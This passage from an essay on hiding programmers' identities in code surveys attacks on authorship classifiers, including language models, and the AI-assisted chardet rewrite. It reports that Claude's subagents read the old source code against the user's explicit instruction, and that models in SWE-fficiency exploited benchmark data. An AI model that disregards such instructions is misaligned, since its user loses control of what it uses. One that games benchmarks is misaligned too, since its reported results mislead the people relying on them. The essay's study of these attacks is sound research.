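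Some clues unexpectedly survived Tigress. It hides the names of library functions by calling them through their memory addresses, but C still requires a description of each function's parameters, which Tigress copies from the library's header file. The functions `abs` and `close` both take one integer and return one, but the parameter is named `__x` in the header for `abs` and `filedes` in the header for `close`, so a classifier can tell the two calls apart.

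To remove such clues, they padded all strings to a minimum length, included every standard header, and deleted the parameter names. They also added at least one call to every library function that appeared anywhere in the 240 programs. The random forest's accuracy fell from 25% to 7%, and the neural network's from 12% to 6%. Their uncertainty scores rose to 0.969 and 0.938, so only the random forest's score passed the threshold.

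None of these repairs changes a program's method, which suggests that most of the signal that remained after Tigress came from habits that have little to do with algorithms. But Tigress had already obscured the programs' structure, and the extra calls to `qsort` also hide which programs really sort. In code that is only normalized, the choice of algorithm remains visible. A useful follow-up would standardize strings, headers and input routines in the normalized programs and retrain the classifiers. The remaining accuracy would then depend more on structure and method.

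The repairs also required access to the classifiers and all the candidates' programs for testing. Horlboge and colleagues warn that a programmer in hiding rarely has either, so the result shows that protection is possible in the laboratory but doesn't provide a tool anyone could rely on.

### Newer classifiers and newer disguises

Both classifiers predate the use of large language models for attribution. Dipongkor and colleagues tested newer models by taking LeetCode solutions that the models had attributed correctly and making one of 28 small changes to each, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Six of the seven language models then misattributed 16% to 29% of the changed programs, compared with 42% for an older neural network. The seventh, Code Llama, misattributed 57%, possibly because the researchers had trained only a small part of it. A normalizer makes many changes at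 once and would probably cause more errors for a static attacker, but an adaptive attacker could train on its output.

Access to the classifier again made a large difference. Renaming variables without it fooled five of the models 21% of the time on average. A method that used the models' internals to choose the new names succeeded 72% of the time.

Imitation can also fool general-purpose language models. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, two such models repeated the same-author test with one program in each pair disguised. They were right 54% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o reached 70% after a warning that somebody might have altered the code. Most of the results are close to chance, though the paper calls this a promising level of robustness. The models had no training on disguised code, so a dedicated adaptive attacker would probably do better.

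More recent methods of disguising code still aim mainly to make a classifier name the wrong author. One method in the review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) compares the author's style with other people's, picks the person the classifier is most likely to name by mistake, and rewrites the code in that person's style. *Misleading Authorship Attribution* pointed out in 2019 that misleading a classifier doesn't guarantee an anonymity set of any useful size.

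Another option is to ask a language model to change the style, but early attempts often broke the program. When Horlboge and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on their contest programs, 11% of the results were not valid C, and another 37% crashed or behaved differently. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only ten Java samples. Their classifier identified the project a sample came from, not the person who wrote it, so the test is weak evidence about anonymity.

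Attackers may also have more than the code. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* trained a model on 398,505 changes to the Linux kernel, each with the developer's message describing it. The model scores two changes by the same person as more similar than two changes by different people 93% of the time, when tested on people who didn't appear in training. Most of this ability comes from the messages, which a code normalizer doesn't change.

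## Writing the program again instead of normalizing it

The normalizers described so far start from a person's program and change it in small steps, so the person's choice of algorithm survives unless a rule replaces it. The alternative is to have another person or a language model write a new program for the same task without seeing the original. The writer might get a description of the task, an interface listing the functions and their parameters, a set of tests, or some combination of these.

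### One program for each task

For the duplicate finders, the description could be "report whether any value occurs more than once in a list of integers". It fits all three solutions, so one new program can replace them. That program would probably use a hash set, but with names and a layout that none of the three people chose.

This works only if the description leaves out the method. If somebody describes each solution separately, the description of the sorting version may well mention sorting, and the new program will sort too. The writer also has to produce the program once and reuse it, because a language model given the same description three times may write three different programs.

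Keeping one existing solution per task and deleting the rest would take less work, and amounts to a lookup table for a finite collection. But this hides only the people whose solutions are deleted. If the hash version is kept, it still shows its author's habits. It is safer to normalize all the solutions first and keep the most common result. In the MIT exercise on computing powers, so many students shared the most common form that it would not identify any one of them.

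Every variant requires knowing which programs do the same job. Programming courses record this, but determining it for code from the internet is the equivalence problem again.

Replacing all three solutions with the hash version also discards the other two methods. That doesn't matter for privacy, but a collection of technical code may be there to teach methods. Sorting would probably still appear elsewhere, for example in programs that find the two closest numbers in a list, but bubble sort might vanish altogether because it is rarely the best choice.

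The writer could hide the authors without this loss by producing one program for every reasonable method, whether or not anybody had submitted it. The collection would then contain all three kinds of duplicate finder, but nobody could tell from it that Ann prefers hash sets. The list of methods would have to come from textbooks instead of the submissions, since a very unusual method could reveal that the one person who uses it had contributed.

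### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026, the Python library chardet went through a rewrite of this kind. Chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses, and it has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted a looser licence, partly because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He rewrote it in five days with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and released the result as version 7.0 under the permissive MIT licence.

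Blanchard says he started the rewrite with an empty repository and a list of requirements, including the same public interface and high accuracy on the test data. He told Claude not to look at the existing code.

The old versions had a hierarchy of *probers*, each of which tested for one encoding or a group of them. The probers read the text in parallel, each keeping a running confidence, and the highest confidence won. Version 7.0 replaces them with a pipeline of 12 stages, a change that an optimizing compiler would never make. Each stage either returns a definite answer or eliminates some of the candidates before the next stage starts. The new version is about 40 times as fast, and its 4,000 lines of Python replace about 10,600 lines plus a large amount of generated code.

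Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout. The average similarity between 6.0 and 7.0 was 0.04%. JPlag found three matches totaling 47 tokens: some import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a row of unrelated short values.

That average is weaker evidence than it seems. Versions 5.2 and 6.0 had the same architecture and the same detection code, yet their average similarity was only 3.3%. JPlag's average measures the matching code against the combined size of both programs, and 6.0 had gained new training code and about 250,000 lines of generated language models. Version 7.0 is so much smaller than 6.0 that the average would have been only about 3% even if Claude had copied every token from 6.0. JPlag's maximum similarity is more informative because it measures the matches against the smaller program. It was 80% between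 5.2 and 6.0, but 1.3% between 6.0 and 7.0.

Even a low maximum doesn't prove that the method is new. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a Lisp translation of chardet would look very different from the original, but most people would still consider it derived. The two architectures are therefore better evidence than the token counts, and they differ. For example, the old code checked multi-byte encodings by following each byte through a table of states, while 7.0 uses Python's decoder to check whether the text is valid.

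### What came through the rewrite

Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. In a statement quoted in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), he called the claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original code.

Blanchard had worked on that code for more than a decade, and Claude had been trained on it. When he asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, it explained the state tables in detail but got the hierarchy of probers wrong and left out several. Claude's subagents, helper processes that it starts for parts of a job, also read old source code in three sessions despite his instructions. In the most serious case, they read all 567 lines of the file that coordinated the old probers. They were looking up how some old parameters behaved, two days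 after Claude had finished the new detection engine.

Blanchard also told Claude to consult some old files, and parts of them are identical in 7.0. These include tables of which languages use which encodings, and of substitutes for characters that an encoding lacks, such as curly quotation marks. Most of these entries are facts that any such library would need. But 7.0 also keeps the old classification of encodings into eras, such as "modern web". Blanchard describes these classifications as his own decisions, and they survived a complete rewrite because they were in the data.

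Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which is practically equivalent to the public domain. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, since nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in 7.0. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the lawyer Heather Meeker says this is probably right as far as copyright goes. Blanchard noted in his account that no court had yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

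But copyright and anonymity are different questions, because a table of eras may be too factual for copyright to protect and still help identify the person who wrote it.

### How much of the old structure comes back

Like Blanchard's rewrite, a port described by Ronacher (2026) in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* ended up with a new design. Ronacher had an AI system port one of his libraries to another programming language using the library's test suite. But larger experiments suggest that whether the design changes depends heavily on what information the writer gets.

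In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rebuild 29 Python libraries. They gave it a description of each library's purpose, a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import, and 30% of the tests. They then compared the modules of each new library with those of the original, on a scale from 0 (no modules in common) to 1 (identical sets). The score was 0.77 for all modules and 0.54 for those not on the list, so the agent recreated about half of the modules it had not been told about.

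In a second condition, the agent also got requirements and architecture documents, which another language model had derived from the original project. The score for unnamed modules rose to 0.63. Some of the similarity may come from the agent's training data, because these are published libraries.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less information. The agents got a finished program, which they could run but not read, and its documentation. Among the new programs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the medians were 3 files and 1,173 lines of code, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the originals. The new programs also had far fewer functions, which were longer on average. In half of all runs, the agent chose a different programming language from the original's.

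The two studies used different agents and programs, so they don't isolate the effect of the interface. But an interface could plausibly pass on the original decomposition. If a test calls `neighbours_match`, the helper function from one of the duplicate finders, the new program has to contain a function of that name and will probably sort the list too. Tests meant to remove a programmer's decomposition should check only what the whole program does.

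### Checking the new program

A normalizer preserves behaviour by definition, but a newly written program may not do what the original did. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so somebody has to test the new program or find a proof for the particular case. Suppose a language model writes this duplicate finder:

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    seen = [False] * 1000
    for x in xs:
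        if seen[x]:
            return True
        seen[x] = True
    return False
```

It passes every test with numbers from 0 to 999. But it stops with an error on a list containing only 1000, and it reports a duplicate in the list 999, −1, because Python treats position −1 as the last position.

Even very large test suites have this weakness. Yang and colleagues' 248,853 tests for 200 programs ran, on average, about 80% of a program's lines. *SpecFirst* (2026), which sets agents a similar task, defines full success as equivalence on the test set only. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried passed all the tests for any program, and the best passed at least 95% of them for only 3% of the programs. Newer models probably do better, but even a perfect score would leave some inputs untested.

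A proof of equivalence covers every input. There may be no way to find one, but checking a finished proof is mechanical. The writer could therefore be an unreliable language model, as long as it supplied a proof with each program and a checker rejected any program without a valid one. Supplying a proof should be easy for the duplicate finders, since the proof that all three are equivalent takes one paragraph.

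Chardet 7.0 is not equivalent to 6.0, so there is no equivalence to prove. Blanchard wanted more accurate detection, so the new version gives different answers for some texts. A rewrite from requirements can improve a program in this way, but the result is then not a normalized version of the original.

One could also ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. *EquiBench* (2025) tests this on 2,400 pairs of programs. The model has to consider all possible inputs, whereas most earlier tests of code reasoning involved a single input. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) found that simple changes to code can make a model misjudge it, which is a serious fault when the task is to recognize the same behaviour in different code. Today's models are much stronger, but without a proof their answers would still be informed guesses.

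### Asking for a better algorithm

Another approach is to show a language model the original program and ask it to improve the algorithm. If the model replaced the nested loops and the sort with a hash set, the three solutions would at least use the same algorithm.

Models don't always respond to such requests. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) gave six models 202 LeetCode problems, with and without the instruction "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm." Most models wrote more efficient solutions with the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 responded most strongly, while Claude 3.7's solutions hardly changed.

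Existing software is harder to improve than a short exercise. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) compared the changes that models and human experts made to speed up real projects. The experts restructured the code so that each element took less work. The models often stopped after an easy gain, added caches, or relied on properties of the benchmark's data, much like the duplicate finder with room for 1,000 numbers. Such a shortcut leaves the original method in place for all other inputs, so the author's choice remains.

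*Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) compared speed-ups proposed by language models with those that developers had made to the same code. The models generally achieved large gains only when they found the same opportunity as the developer. If one method is clearly the fastest, separate optimizations may therefore converge on it. That would merge more solutions but remove the slower methods from the collection.

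### The rewriter's own signature

A rewrite replaces the original author's habits with the new writer's. Language models have recognizable habits too. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) distinguished model-written from human-written code with 93% accuracy, against a baseline of 78%. The best clues were the length of the sample, whether it contained functions, and the number of imports.

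Classifiers can often identify which model wrote a program as well. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs that 20 models had written for 250 tasks. Their classifier identified the right model 86% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. When they trained and tested it on transformed code, its accuracy was 84% after a tool had shortened the names in the code, and 80% after they had obfuscated the programs and partly restored them.

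Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on deeper structure and data flow. That may be true, but shortening names leaves strings and library calls intact, and these helped identify human authors in the experiments by Horlboge and colleagues. Each model had also solved every task ten times, so the classifier may have seen very similar programs in training. This doesn't seem to explain much of the result, however, because a related classifier for five models lost only 1–2% on 500 programs for new tasks.

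*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* reports 95% accuracy in identifying which of five models wrote a C program. Removing comments lowered one classifier's accuracy from 93% to 85%. The 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates, such as sorting an array of a given size, so the training data probably included programs very similar to the test programs.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Code Fingerprints* by testing on 228 LeetCode tasks that were absent from training. Their classifier distinguished four models with 93% accuracy on code without comments and 98% on code with them. Code for easy tasks was often harder to attribute, possibly because every model gives the same standard solution. The clues in uncommented code included variable names, operators, control flow and, for DeepSeek, functions that work with a stack, the only one of these clues that comes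 close to a choice of data structure.

Language models also have some success recognizing each other's code without special training, and *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes this success to surface cues. None of these studies tested code that had gone through a strong normalizer, which would remove many of those cues.

If one model rewrites everyone's code from descriptions that don't reveal the original authors' choices, the model's signature is harmless to those authors because it identifies only the model.

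Rewriting protects the author less if the model sees the original code. In *Attributing ChatGPT-Transformed Synthetic Code*, Choi, Alkinoon and colleagues asked ChatGPT to transform programs written by people and by ChatGPT itself. A classifier trained to recognize the styles of 204 programmers often attributed the transformed programs to the wrong author, and it found at most 12 styles among them. A second classifier could distinguish ChatGPT's output from human code with up to 93% accuracy. The first classifier had learned from the programmers' ordinary code, but an adaptive attacker would train on transformed code and might then recognize choices that ChatGPT had left unchanged.

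Rewriting is less useful for proposals to train AI without models of people. The language model that writes the new programs learned from human code and text, so it may add a password reset without being asked. The task descriptions also come from people.
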